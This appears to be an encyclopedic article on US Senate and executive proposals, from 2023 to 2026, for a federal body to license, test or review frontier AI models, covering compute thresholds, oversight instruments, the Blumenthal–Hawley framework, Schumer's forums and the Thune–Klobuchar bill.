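# Proposals in the US Congress for a federal body to oversee frontier AI

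## What an oversight body for advanced AI would do, and how a Senate bill becomes law

Since 2023, members of the United States Senate have repeatedly proposed that a federal body license, test or review the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Some wanted a new agency and others an office inside an existing department. Their drafts range from requiring information filings to banning the release of a model without permission. By early December 2026, Congress had enacted none of them. A convenient general name for such a body is "oversight entity", which Senator Mitt Romney's group used in 2024. It covers any federal office, board, program or agency tasked with overseeing these models.

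### Frontier models and the compute threshold

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. That definition works badly in a statute because the most capable models change every few months. A company also needs to know whether a rule applies before it pays for a training run, when nobody can yet measure what the finished model will be able to do. Most drafters have therefore used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, which a company can estimate in advance. A compute threshold is the amount above which a rule applies to a model.

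The usual threshold is 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. A training run's total is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the length of the run in seconds, less an allowance for idle time. A leading AI chip of 2023 performed roughly 10^15 operations per second, so one chip would need about 3,000 years to reach the threshold. A cluster of 25,000 would need 46 days at full speed, but perhaps three or four months in practice because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

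The argument for counting compute is partly that models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable, though better algorithms have weakened that link since 2023. Counting compute is also practical, because few companies can afford a run of this size and a government can question whoever sold the chips or rented out the data center. The main objection is that operations measure the effort put into training, which may not track danger. A fairly small model trained on genetic sequences could matter more to a bioweapons specialist than a huge one that writes good prose.

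Drafters often answer this objection by pairing the number with a description of the model. AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), a copy of the Romney group's proposal in a database of AI policy documents, covers models that exceed 10^26 operations and are either broadly capable or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The second condition reflects the chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear (CBRN) and cyber-attack risks that recur in nearly all these proposals.

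### The instruments, from weakest to strongest

An oversight body can do only what its statute allows, and two proposals that list the same dangers may differ greatly in the powers they would grant. The table lists oversight powers roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Instrument | What the developer must do | What the government learns | What the government can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Tell the government that it or its model exists, with set information | Who is building what | Nothing, apart from fining those who stay off the list |
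| Reporting | Send information on plans, security, test results or failures | How the work is going, by the developer's own account | Nothing directly |
| Self-certification | Formally declare that a system meets a required standard | Which company vouches for which system | False declarations, after the fact, through penalties |
| Mandatory testing | Run set tests or submit the model to them | Measured results | Nothing, unless the law attaches a consequence to failure |
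| Pre-deployment review | Hand over the model or its test results before release | What the model can do while the developer still holds it | Release during any waiting period, and longer if the law lets the agency object |
| Licensing | Get permission first | Whatever the applicant has to prove | The activity itself, until the agency agrees |

Deployment here means releasing a model, selling it or giving anyone access to it outside the developer's custody. A rule that applies at deployment does not cover a model that a company trains and uses only in-house.

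American law already uses most of these instruments. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the regulator later tests some cars and can force a recall. Companies planning a large merger must notify the antitrust authorities and wait, usually thirty days, after which they may go ahead unless the government acts. A drug company must have the Food and Drug Administration's approval before it sells a new medicine. Agency delay therefore lets a merger proceed but keeps a drug off the market. Much of the dispute over licensing AI is about who should bear the consequences when an agency is slow or understaffed.

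These categories include several narrower duties. Red-teaming is testing a model by deliberately trying to make it behave harmfully, for instance by coaxing it into helping with a pathogen. A law can require red-teaming, or it can require only that companies report the results of any red-teaming they have done, which is much weaker. Incident reporting is a duty to tell the government about serious failures or near misses, usually within a fixed time. Know-your-customer rules require sellers of chips and cloud computing to identify and vet their buyers, which gives the government a source of information other than the developer.

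The ranking is rough, because a reporting duty backed by heavy fines may change a company's behavior more than a license that an agency grants to every applicant.

### What the executive branch had without Congress

Presidents can create some of these instruments on their own authority. Joe Biden did so in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Its reporting requirements relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defense. Companies developing the largest models, or intending to, had to tell the government about their training plans, the security around them, who held the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which anyone with a copy can run) and the results of red-team tests.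 Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were.

The order set interim thresholds to apply until the Commerce Department set permanent ones. These were 10^26 operations for models in general, 10^23 for models that learned mainly from biological sequence data, and a capacity of 10^20 operations per second for a cluster. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one as a concession to the objection that small models can be dangerous. The cluster threshold was high enough that the 25,000 chips in the earlier example would have fallen below it, though they could still have produced a reportable model in a few months.

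The order also covered cloud computing. Biden's message to Congress, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*, describes new record-keeping and reporting requirements concerning foreign persons who use American "Infrastructure as a Service," meaning computing power rented over the internet. Biden based these requirements, which broadly amounted to a know-your-customer rule for foreign customers only, on an existing national emergency over malicious cyber activity.

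The order gave no agency the power to delay a training run or a release. Companies had to disclose the results of any red-teaming they did, but they did not have to do any. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. Three days later he signed a second order requiring agencies to review what they had done under the revoked one. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on a later science initiative describes this as a reversal of "harmful Biden Administration AI policies." Trump could end the reporting duty without Congress because it rested on an executive order rather than a law.

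In November 2023 the Commerce Department also set up the AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards and has little experience enforcing rules. The institute relied on voluntary agreements. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*, it announced its first testing agreements, with the developers Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It also carried out a joint pre-deployment evaluation with its British counterpart.

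The institute continued after the executive order ended. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as partners in May 2026. By then it had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

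The office has since been renamed again. In September 2026 Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence," which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as the start of an era of "Super Intelligence." Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found some agencies still using the old term. NIST has adopted the new one, and its page for the office is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The agreements of May 2026 use the older initials, CAISI, which remain more familiar.

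The job description on that page is a fair summary of what the government can do today. CAISI helps industry write voluntary standards, makes voluntary agreements with developers, and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." It also evaluates models from rival countries, some of which it can test without the developer's consent because their weights are public. For example, it assessed GLM-5.2, whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026. CAISI can examine an unreleased American model only to the extent that the developer agrees.

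CAISI also lacked a founding statute, which is why a secretary could rename it and rewrite its priorities without a vote. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that on June 25, 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the center into law. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for the center from fiscal 2027 through 2032, whereas Congress had given it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. A founding statute would make the center harder to abolish, but would not by itself require any developer to cooperate. The executive measures of 2026, including the order that the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains, are no substitute for a statute.

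### Frameworks, bills and laws

Many Senate proposals on AI began as frameworks, and some never became bills. A framework is a statement of principles, often a page or two long. It gets no bill number or committee referral, and senators cannot vote it into law. Frameworks appeal to sponsors because they can agree on a direction while leaving the hard choices open. The Romney group's framework, for example, listed four options for where to put its oversight entity without choosing one. A bill has to name the office, define the models covered and set the penalties, and it usually specifies how much money Congress may spend.

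Labels for these documents can mislead. AGORA lists the Romney framework as "enacted" on the day of its release, though the text describes it as a proposal and Congress never voted on it. Journalists also use "framework" for long draft bills, as Roll Call does with one by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their draft would combine a statute for CAISI with preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Such a draft contains legal language but has no standing in Congress until a member introduces it. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* covers a draft bill and a framework from the same day. The draft bill, from a House Democrat, would help injured people sue AI developers. The framework, from the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, addresses catastrophic risks.

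### The route of a Senate bill

Any senator can introduce a bill, alone or with cosponsors, and it then receives a number. The Senate parliamentarian normally refers it to the one committee that handles the bill's main subject. The sponsors might not be on that committee. The committee's chair decides whether the bill gets a hearing or a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full Senate. Most bills stop in committee without a vote.

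House committees hold markups too. At the markup of his bill, Obernolte offered one amendment to raise CAISI's authorized funding from $20 million to $100 million a year and another to lift a cap on the number of technical experts it could hire. He withdrew both, conceding that nobody yet knew the right figures. The $20 million was only an authorization, or permission to spend. Congress provides the money itself through separate appropriations bills, so an oversight body can exist in law and still have almost no staff.

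A bill that leaves a Senate committee goes on a calendar. The majority leader by custom controls which bills the Senate takes up, and can also bring up a bill that never had a markup. Floor time is scarce because debate generally has no time limit. Ending debate on most bills, a step called cloture, takes the votes of 60 of the 100 senators. Opponents can force one cloture vote on whether to take up the bill and another on the bill itself. Final passage needs only a simple majority. Neither party held 60 seats at any point from 2023 through 2026, so a contested AI bill needed votes from both parties.

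The Senate can pass a bill in moments, without a recorded vote, by unanimous consent. A single objection prevents this. Senators often signal their objections privately in advance, so a bill may stall with little public trace of who opposed it.

The House, with its own committees and leaders, must then pass identical text, and the president must sign it. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Sponsors of smaller measures often try to avoid much of the wait by attaching their text to a large bill that Congress feels obliged to pass, especially the annual defense authorization. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which coordinates federal AI research, became law this way. CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* identifies it as one division of Public Law 116-283, the defense act for fiscal 2021. Trump had vetoed that act for unrelated reasons,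 and the Senate completed the override on January 1, 2021, two days before that Congress ended.

Each Congress lasts two years, and any bill that has not become law by its end dies, whatever stage it has reached. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the next Congress, but it gets a new number and starts over at committee referral. Bills from 2023 and 2024 expired this way on January 3, 2025, and those from 2025 and 2026 will expire on January 3, 2027.

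## The Blumenthal–Hawley licensing framework, September 2023

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published their proposal to license AI developers in September 2023, a few days before the last of three hearings on AI that their subcommittee held that year. Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, and Hawley, from Missouri, was its senior Republican. They disagree about most things, but both are former state attorneys general, and both thought Congress had made a serious mistake by leaving social media companies largely alone in their early years.

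### Who wanted a licensing agency

The first hearing, on May 16, came less than six months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. Blumenthal opened it by playing a clone of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then asked Congress to regulate companies like his. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he suggested licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold.

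Altman went into more detail when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three rules they would impose if they were in charge. Altman wanted a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke licenses. Models would have to pass specific tests before release, for instance on whether they could copy themselves and escape from the developer's control, and independent experts would check the results. He told Senator Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that he wanted licensing for the much more powerful systems he expected later, not for the models of 2023.

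Gary Marcus, an emeritus psychology professor at New York University and a persistent critic of the AI companies, wanted more, and thought the United States probably needed a Cabinet-level organization. He modeled his proposal on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Before releasing a product to 100 million people, a company would have to argue that the product's benefits outweighed its harms, and qualified outsiders would review the argument. The agency would monitor products after release and could recall them.

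Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, disagreed. IBM favored what she called precision regulation, which would regulate particular uses of AI, most strictly where the risk is greatest, but not the technology itself. When Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether there should be an agency for AI, she answered, "I don't think so," though she accepted that some tools might need a license. Later she conceded to Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, that existing regulators lacked resources and legal powers, and told Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, that she could imagine the need for a specialized agency.

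In May, Graham was the senator most enthusiastic about licensing. He compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody may build a plant without a license, and wanted an agency that could put a company out of business. Hawley, the Republican who would later put his name to the licensing framework, was the most skeptical of its main idea. He said agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate" and preferred to create a federal right to sue, so that anyone harmed by AI could go to court. Marcus replied that a lawsuit can take a decade or more.

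Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, testified at the July 25 hearing with two academic computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Amodei asked for a testing and auditing regime for powerful new models. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) described his research as a search for ways to keep power, forever, over entities that will become more powerful than people. As FedScoop (2023) reported, he told the senators that no government agency could match the resources going into private AI systems. He also supported forcing companies to recall systems that break the rules. The gap in resources is a problem for any regulator, but it is also an argument for licensing, because an agency that cannot keep up with the companies' research has good reason to make them show first that their systems are safe.

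Blumenthal and Hawley had published their framework by the third hearing, on September 12, and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, was its warmest supporter among the witnesses. In his written testimony, which Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023) introduces, he called it "a strong and positive step." According to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025), he asked at the hearing for licenses for advanced models and high-risk uses, and for an independent agency to oversee them. He added that one agency could not do everything, and that the FDA, for example, should keep approving drugs and learn to assess the AI in them.

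William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, was less supportive. He accepted that AI services in high-risk sectors might need tighter licensing "when necessary," but he thought existing law already covered many uses, and he did not ask for a new agency. He dismissed uncontrollable general AI as science fiction. However, *Oversight of AI* (2023), an account of the hearing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that he also warned that frontier models might have unexpected capabilities that are hard to detect.

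Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, took no clear side on the agency. He praised the senators for using many tools at once but warned that audits, assessments and certifications were "half measures" that companies would turn into box-checking.

### The five parts of the framework

Hawley had come to support licensing within weeks of the May hearing. In June he circulated his own outline to colleagues. Axios' *Scoop* lists the outline's five points: a right for individuals to sue over harm from AI, stiff fines for collecting sensitive personal data without consent, limits on offering AI to children, a ban on importing Chinese AI technology or helping China develop it, and licenses to create generative models.

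The joint document, the Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act, followed on September 8. It is a single page, which AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) reproduces in full. It has five parts:

1. **Licensing.** An independent oversight body would register and license companies that develop certain kinds of AI.
2. **Legal accountability.** Both the oversight body and private citizens could act against companies whose systems breach privacy, violate civil rights or cause other harms that a court would recognize. Congress would clarify that Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields websites from lawsuits over what their users post, does not protect AI. It would also ban some harms directly, including sexual deepfakes of real people made without their consent, AI-generated child sexual abuse material and election interference.
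3. **National security.** Export controls and sanctions would limit the transfer of advanced models and chips to China, Russia and other adversaries, and to countries that commit gross human rights violations.
4. **Transparency.** Developers would disclose essential facts about training data, accuracy, limitations and safety, and give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate models. Users would have a right to know that they are dealing with an AI system, and providers would have to watermark deepfakes or label them in some other technical way.
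5. **Consumers and children.** Companies using AI for consequential decisions would have to tell people and offer them a human review. Consumers would control how AI systems use their personal data, and Congress would place strict limits on generative AI involving children.

The framework covers almost everything in Hawley's June outline. Its transparency section is closer to what Blumenthal had asked for when he opened the May hearing, including mandatory testing, disclosure of known risks and access for independent researchers. The framework also partly addressed Hawley's worry about regulatory capture by combining an agency with private lawsuits. If the agency became too friendly with the companies, injured people could still sue them.

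### The oversight body's powers

Companies would have to register with the oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. GPT-4 was OpenAI's most capable model at the time. Licensing would require a company to register information about its models and maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance (controls on the data it collects and trains on) and reporting of adverse incidents.

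These conditions apply to the company, and the license does not depend on how any particular model performs in tests. A developer could run a good testing program, find something alarming and still meet every condition. An FDA approval, by contrast, depends on the trial results for a specific drug. The framework is closer to a hospital's operating license, which depends mainly on how the institution runs itself.

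The body could audit companies that applied for a license, but the text does not mention audits after a license is granted. Congress would also consider letting state attorneys general enforce the same rules, so states could act even if the federal agency were weak or understaffed. Blumenthal told the September hearing that he and Hawley, both former state attorneys general, had "a deep and abiding affection" for the office's enforcement powers.

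The body would run a public database where consumers and researchers could look up AI models and systems, including significant incidents and failures that had caused harm. It would also monitor and report on technological developments and the economic effects of AI, such as changes in employment. Blumenthal had told Altman in May that mass job losses were his biggest nightmare, but the body's only role on jobs would be to report on them, and Blumenthal acknowledged in September that the framework did not deal with unemployment directly.

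Staff would be subject to strong conflict-of-interest rules. The senators meant these to guard against capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates, and the "revolving door," through which officials leave for jobs at the companies they have been supervising.

The framework does not mention revoking a license, recalling a model or fining a company that operates without permission. This is surprising because Graham and Altman had both called for a license that an agency could take away, and Marcus and Russell had both wanted recalls. The second part mentions "oversight body enforcement" against companies that cause harm, but does not specify a sanction.

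### What the senators left undecided

Some of the framework's gaps were deliberate. Smith praised it for not trying to answer every question, and Blumenthal said he had circulated it to invite criticism. But several of the missing answers would have determined what kind of agency the framework proposed.

The framework would have required licenses on two different grounds. It covered GPT-4 because it was a very capable model with thousands of possible uses. It covered facial recognition systems because of how people use them, even if the underlying model is small and cheap. A developer usually knows how large its model is, but it may not know that a customer will use it to identify faces. The framework had no compute threshold and no list of dangerous capabilities, although Altman had discussed both in May. He told Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, that a compute threshold would be the easiest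 to set but would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on capabilities, such as the ability to help create new biological agents.

Readers of the final one-page framework disagreed about whom it covered. Crowell & Moring read it as requiring both groups of developers to register and seek a license. Inside Privacy (2023), a legal blog with contributors from the firm Covington, mentioned only general-purpose models when it explained who must register. At the hearing, Blumenthal described licenses for companies "engaged in high-risk AI development," which could mean either group or both.

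In September, Ossoff asked Smith whether the license would be to train a model, to sell access to it or to deploy it. Smith said it should mostly be a license to deploy, like the certification a new Boeing airliner needs from the Federal Aviation Administration before an airline can fly it. For training, he suggested that a company might only have to tell an independent authority when a run began and ended. Hawley's June outline was much stricter, calling for licenses to create generative models. The joint framework covers companies "developing" models but requires "pre-deployment" testing, so a bill based on it could have required a license for training or only for deployment. A license for deployment alone would not cover a model that a company kept in-house.

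The witnesses had offered three different tests for what a license applicant must prove. Marcus wanted applicants to show that benefits outweigh harms, Altman wanted set examinations with pass marks, and Smith wanted certification to industry standards backed by national regulation. The senators chose none of them. CSET, a Georgetown University research center on security and emerging technology, was open to a licensing agency but argued that Congress first had to define the safety, responsibility and harm that licensed companies would answer for. It offered its work on a database of AI incidents as a starting point.

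The word "independent" suggests that the oversight body would be a commission outside the Cabinet departments, but the page does not mention commissioners, terms of office or a parent agency. It also does not give a budget or propose fees on applicants. Blumenthal had warned in May that Congress could create ten new agencies, but that companies would "run circles around them" if the agencies lacked money and scientific expertise.

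### The arguments for and against licensing

Supporters wanted licensing because a company would have to satisfy a regulator before going ahead. Liability applies only after harm has happened, and the victim has to find a lawyer, identify the cause and wait. Smith called licensing "real accountability" and compared it to requiring drivers to have a license. The power to withdraw a license would also give an agency a threat that even a very rich company has to take seriously.

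The most common objection was that licensing would protect the leading companies. Hawley worried that companies would come to control the officials who supervised them. Marcus described an agency that regulates in appearance only, while its paperwork keeps out small competitors because only large companies can afford it. Altman also named that danger, and Blumenthal warned in May that rules could help "the big guys to get bigger."

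The conflict-of-interest rules address Hawley's version of the concern but do little about Marcus's. Four compliance programs would take a much larger share of a small developer's income than of Microsoft's. Altman proposed a high threshold so that the burden would fall on OpenAI, Google and a few others, while startups and researchers worked under lighter rules. That could work for general-purpose models, but it would help small facial recognition companies less, because the framework would have covered them regardless of size.

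The companies' positions fit their interests. OpenAI and its main backer, Microsoft, were already ahead and could have absorbed the cost of a license. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to train a model, so it stood to lose if fewer people did. But the leading firms' interests don't fully explain the support for licensing, since Marcus, who had no frontier model to protect, asked for a stricter regime than Altman did.

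Open models are harder to fit into the framework. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot monitor or recall the copies, and it may never hear about an incident involving one. Dally pointed out that the parameters of even very large models would fit on a large USB drive. Ossoff asked how anyone could know what people were running on an offline device, and Hartzog replied that trying to track everything would take unprecedented surveillance and still fail.

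Altman wanted to spare the open-source community by keeping smaller models out of the licensing system, but he also admitted that a smaller model could cause great harm. Smith gave the example of a university researcher who might publish a model that did only four things well, one of which was helping to create the next pandemic virus. He said Microsoft was trying to build safety controls into its data centers so that open models could run there under supervision. Those controls do not cover a copy on a private machine.

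All this is a strong argument against relying on rules after release, but a much weaker one against a check before release, when there is still only one copy and one developer. For an open model, that check may be the government's last useful opportunity to act. The main disagreement is over whether an official should be able to stop a researcher from publishing a model, and the framework does not mention open models.

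Dally argued that strict American rules on creating models would slow innovation by sending the best people elsewhere, because no company or country controls a chokepoint in AI. He favored regulating use and deployment instead. Altman also warned that an agency might slow American industry while China moved faster. Smith responded with the example of civil aviation, where common industry standards, national regulation and international coordination have worked together since the 1940s. Blumenthal added that foreign airlines had looked to American regulators when Boeing had to fix its 737 MAX after crashes.

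The aviation comparison holds only in part. An airline cannot acquire a Boeing 737 in secret, but anyone can download the capable models that Chinese developers now publish. Those models make an American license less effective against misuse, but a license would still have some use because companies that want to sell to American businesses have to follow American law. Dally's argument is mostly about licenses for training, and it is much weaker against licenses for deployment, which he thought the government could regulate effectively.

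IBM's alternative was to leave the job to existing regulators, each in its own field. Blumenthal answered that nobody thinks general consumer law makes specific rules for medical devices unnecessary. Hirono had also objected to this approach in May, because the same chatbot can write a joke or help with election fraud, which makes a general-purpose model hard to sort by its uses. But she also said she could not picture a licensing scheme that would cover something so vast. Kennedy thought in September that Congress was "not nearly ready" to write a proper bill, and he expected small steps. He and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, were promoting a simple bill that would require companies to disclose AI-generated content and who owns the system behind it.

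Hartzog criticized the framework from the opposite direction, arguing that once Congress starts designing guardrails, it stops asking whether some systems should exist. He wanted outright bans on emotion recognition, predictive policing, social scoring and biometric surveillance in public spaces. The senators proposed to license developers of facial recognition, which Hartzog considered dangerous in any form, and a license can make such a product look respectable.

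### The bill that did not come

Blumenthal said in September that he hoped for legislation by the end of 2023. Inside Privacy reports that he also told a Connecticut news outlet he hoped to have a "detailed legislative proposal" ready by then. The two senators did not turn the licensing framework into a bill before that Congress ended in January 2025.

Blumenthal and Hawley had already introduced one piece of the framework in June 2023, as a short bill to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230. Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent that December, but Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. On the day of the September hearing, Hawley also joined the Democrats Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota and Chris Coons of Delaware and the Republican Susan Collins of Maine in introducing a bill against deceptive AI-generated content in elections.

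The subcommittee held another oversight hearing in September 2024, with witnesses who included former employees of Google and OpenAI (Hendrix, 2024). By then, other senators had also proposed plans. In 2025, Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a bill for mandatory AI testing at the Energy Department.

By the time Smith testified in public in September 2023, much of the Senate's attention had already gone to a private forum on AI that the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, was holding for senators. Smith was due to attend it the next day. Blumenthal called the two efforts complementary, and Hawley thanked Smith for answering questions in public.

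## The Senate leadership's forums and the two committee bills, 2023 to 2024

Schumer's first forum met on September 13, 2023, the day after Smith testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee. Schumer, a New York Democrat, ran the series with three other senators: Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and the Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. Schumer's group began by trying to educate the Senate, whereas Blumenthal and Hawley had begun with a list of powers for a new regulator. Because Schumer decided which bills reached the floor, anything his group endorsed would have had better prospects than a one-page framework from a subcommittee.

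### Nine closed forums

The four senators described the process in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called the roadmap. They held three briefings for senators in the summer of 2023, the last of them classified. That fall they held nine "AI Insight Forums" with a total of more than 150 experts. The subjects included jobs, elections, privacy, copyright and national security, and the eighth forum dealt with safeguarding against AI risks.

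The forums were closed to the public. Senators moderated, and their colleagues and staff could listen. The group wanted experts from different camps to challenge each other candidly, which witnesses rarely do at a televised hearing. The forums produced prepared statements, but there is no public transcript of the arguments, as there is of Altman's exchange with Kennedy in May 2023.

Of the 31 people on the guest list for the opening forum, 15 worked for technology companies. They included Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and the chief executives of Google and Microsoft. Union leaders, civil rights advocates and a few independent researchers filled many of the other places. Later forums were smaller and more mixed. The one on high-impact uses included the head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI, the president of the National Fair Housing Alliance and Arvind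 Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist.

### What the roadmap asked for

The group published its roadmap on May 15, 2024. Its most concrete request was at least $32 billion a year for AI research and development outside defense. The senators were much less definite about oversight.

The group encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and "not to release AI systems that cannot meet industry standards." This was advice, with no agency to enforce it. After most of a year on the subject, the group asked committees to work out when the law should require developers to have a model evaluated before deployment, rather than recommending mandatory testing itself.

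Forum participants had proposed sorting models by technical measures such as training compute, or by use, to decide which deserve attention. The senators preferred to focus on capabilities, meaning what a system can do, and suggested proxy measures where tests are not yet good enough. For high-risk uses, they said committees could "if necessary" write case-by-case requirements for transparency, testing and evaluation.

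The roadmap does not mention licensing or propose a new regulator. Its closest suggestion is that committees explore whether AI needs an Information Sharing and Analysis Center, the kind of clearinghouse banks and electric utilities already use to exchange warnings about cyberattacks. The senators also wanted Congress to fund the AI Safety Institute. In April, Romney's group had sent them four options for an oversight entity, but they did not choose one in the roadmap.

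The chapter on national security contains the strictest ideas. The group asked committees to work out when powerful AI systems should face export controls. It also wanted a way to decide when a system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as the Energy Department does with nuclear weapons data. Classification would restrict a company far more than a license would, but here too the senators only asked committees to develop a framework.

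The Washington Times (2024) reported that the roadmap proposed no specific legislation and was meant to guide committees as they shaped individual bills. The roadmap does endorse some bills already before the Senate, such as one to give researchers access to computing power. It cites the Cantwell–Young bill, but only for its prize competitions. It does not mention the Thune–Klobuchar bill, which by then had been in committee for six months.

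### Was leaving it to the committees a mistake?

*US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected reactions the day after the report's release. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, called the forums "a stalling tactic" that diverted momentum for regulation into a closed process dominated by companies. Alondra Nelson, who had led the Biden White House's work on an AI Bill of Rights, objected to the secrecy and thought compromise had stripped corporate accountability from the result. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen said the senators had avoided the issue by leaving it to the committees.

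Much of the criticism was not about frontier models. The American Civil Liberties Union pointed to software that wrongly links tenants to other people's eviction records. Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, counted three uses of the word "bias" in the document, two of them in the appendix.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, praised the senators in *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) for educating the chamber about AI. But it feared that deferring to committees would delay legislation until it was too late, particularly with an election in November. The institute wanted licensing, independent auditors who could block a release, and a central federal authority that might begin inside the Commerce or Energy Department. A model would fall under the system if it met any one of several thresholds, such as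 10^25 operations of training compute or 100 billion parameters.

They also noticed a tension in the group's reasoning. The four senators had formed their group because AI did not fit within any single committee's jurisdiction. General-purpose models are the clearest example, since schools, hospitals and banks can all use the same model. Yet the roadmap returned responsibility for these models to the committees that the group had set out to supplement.

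The senators defended the roadmap as a way to "complement the traditional congressional committee-driven policy process" by finding areas of agreement, and said its list was not exhaustive. Young called it the most comprehensive set of bipartisan AI recommendations the legislative branch had ever issued, according to Ripon Advance's *Young, Rounds release AI policy roadmap*. IBM's chief executive promised to help carry it out. Committees have the staff who draft bills, and a text that four senators wrote in private might have annoyed the chairs whose cooperation it needed.

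The record supports part of each side's case. Working through the committees was a real option, because two relevant bills already existed and the Commerce Committee approved both within eleven weeks of the roadmap. But the Thune–Klobuchar bill had waited six months when the roadmap came out, and the Congress had less than eight months left. It is harder to say whether the forums caused the wait, but they did not produce a decision on licensing or mandatory testing that the committees could have used.

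### The Thune–Klobuchar bill

John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act with Klobuchar on November 15, 2023. The law firm Akin Gump called it his "long-awaited AI certification bill" in Akin Gump's *Senators Introduce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation and Accountability Act* (2023). Its number was S.3312, and its eight sponsors eventually included four from each party. The official print, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023), contains the original text and the version that the Commerce Committee substituted for it in 2024. The basic design is the same in both. In the committee's version, the classes of system work like this:

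| Class | Which systems it covers | Who has the duty | What the Commerce Department gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative | Systems that generate content for users of an online platform | The platform's operator | Nothing routinely, because the notice goes to users |
| High-impact | Systems that make, or largely take over, decisions about a person's access to housing, jobs, credit, education, health care, government services or insurance | The deployer | A transparency report before deployment and every year after |
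| Critical-impact | Systems that make or help make decisions about collecting or analyzing biometric data without consent, running critical infrastructure, or criminal justice | The deployer, if it is not a government body | An outline of a risk assessment, and a certificate of compliance with testing standards |

A deployer is an organization that uses or operates a system, for itself or for others. The bill exempts systems that only the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies use.

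A system counts as high-impact or critical-impact only if it also poses a significant risk to safety or violates people's rights. The deployer would have to make that judgment first, and few companies will conclude that their own hiring software violates constitutional rights. The original text was easier to enforce on this point because it covered systems that posed a significant risk to rights, even if they had not violated them.

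The committee also narrowed the rule for generative AI. The 2023 version covered almost any consumer website or app except those of smaller companies, while the 2024 version covers platforms that mainly provide a forum for content from their users. A social network would have to tell people that it shows them AI-generated content, but a company offering a chatbot on its own site probably would not.

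A bank that used AI to decide on loans would send the Commerce Department a transparency report before starting and then once a year. The report would describe what the system does and how the bank manages AI risks, measures them and allocates resources to them. The original bill's list also included the testing performed before each deployment, which the committee's list omits. The bank could withhold trade secrets and confidential business information. If another federal regulator already supervised the bank's risk management, Commerce would treat the bank as compliant.

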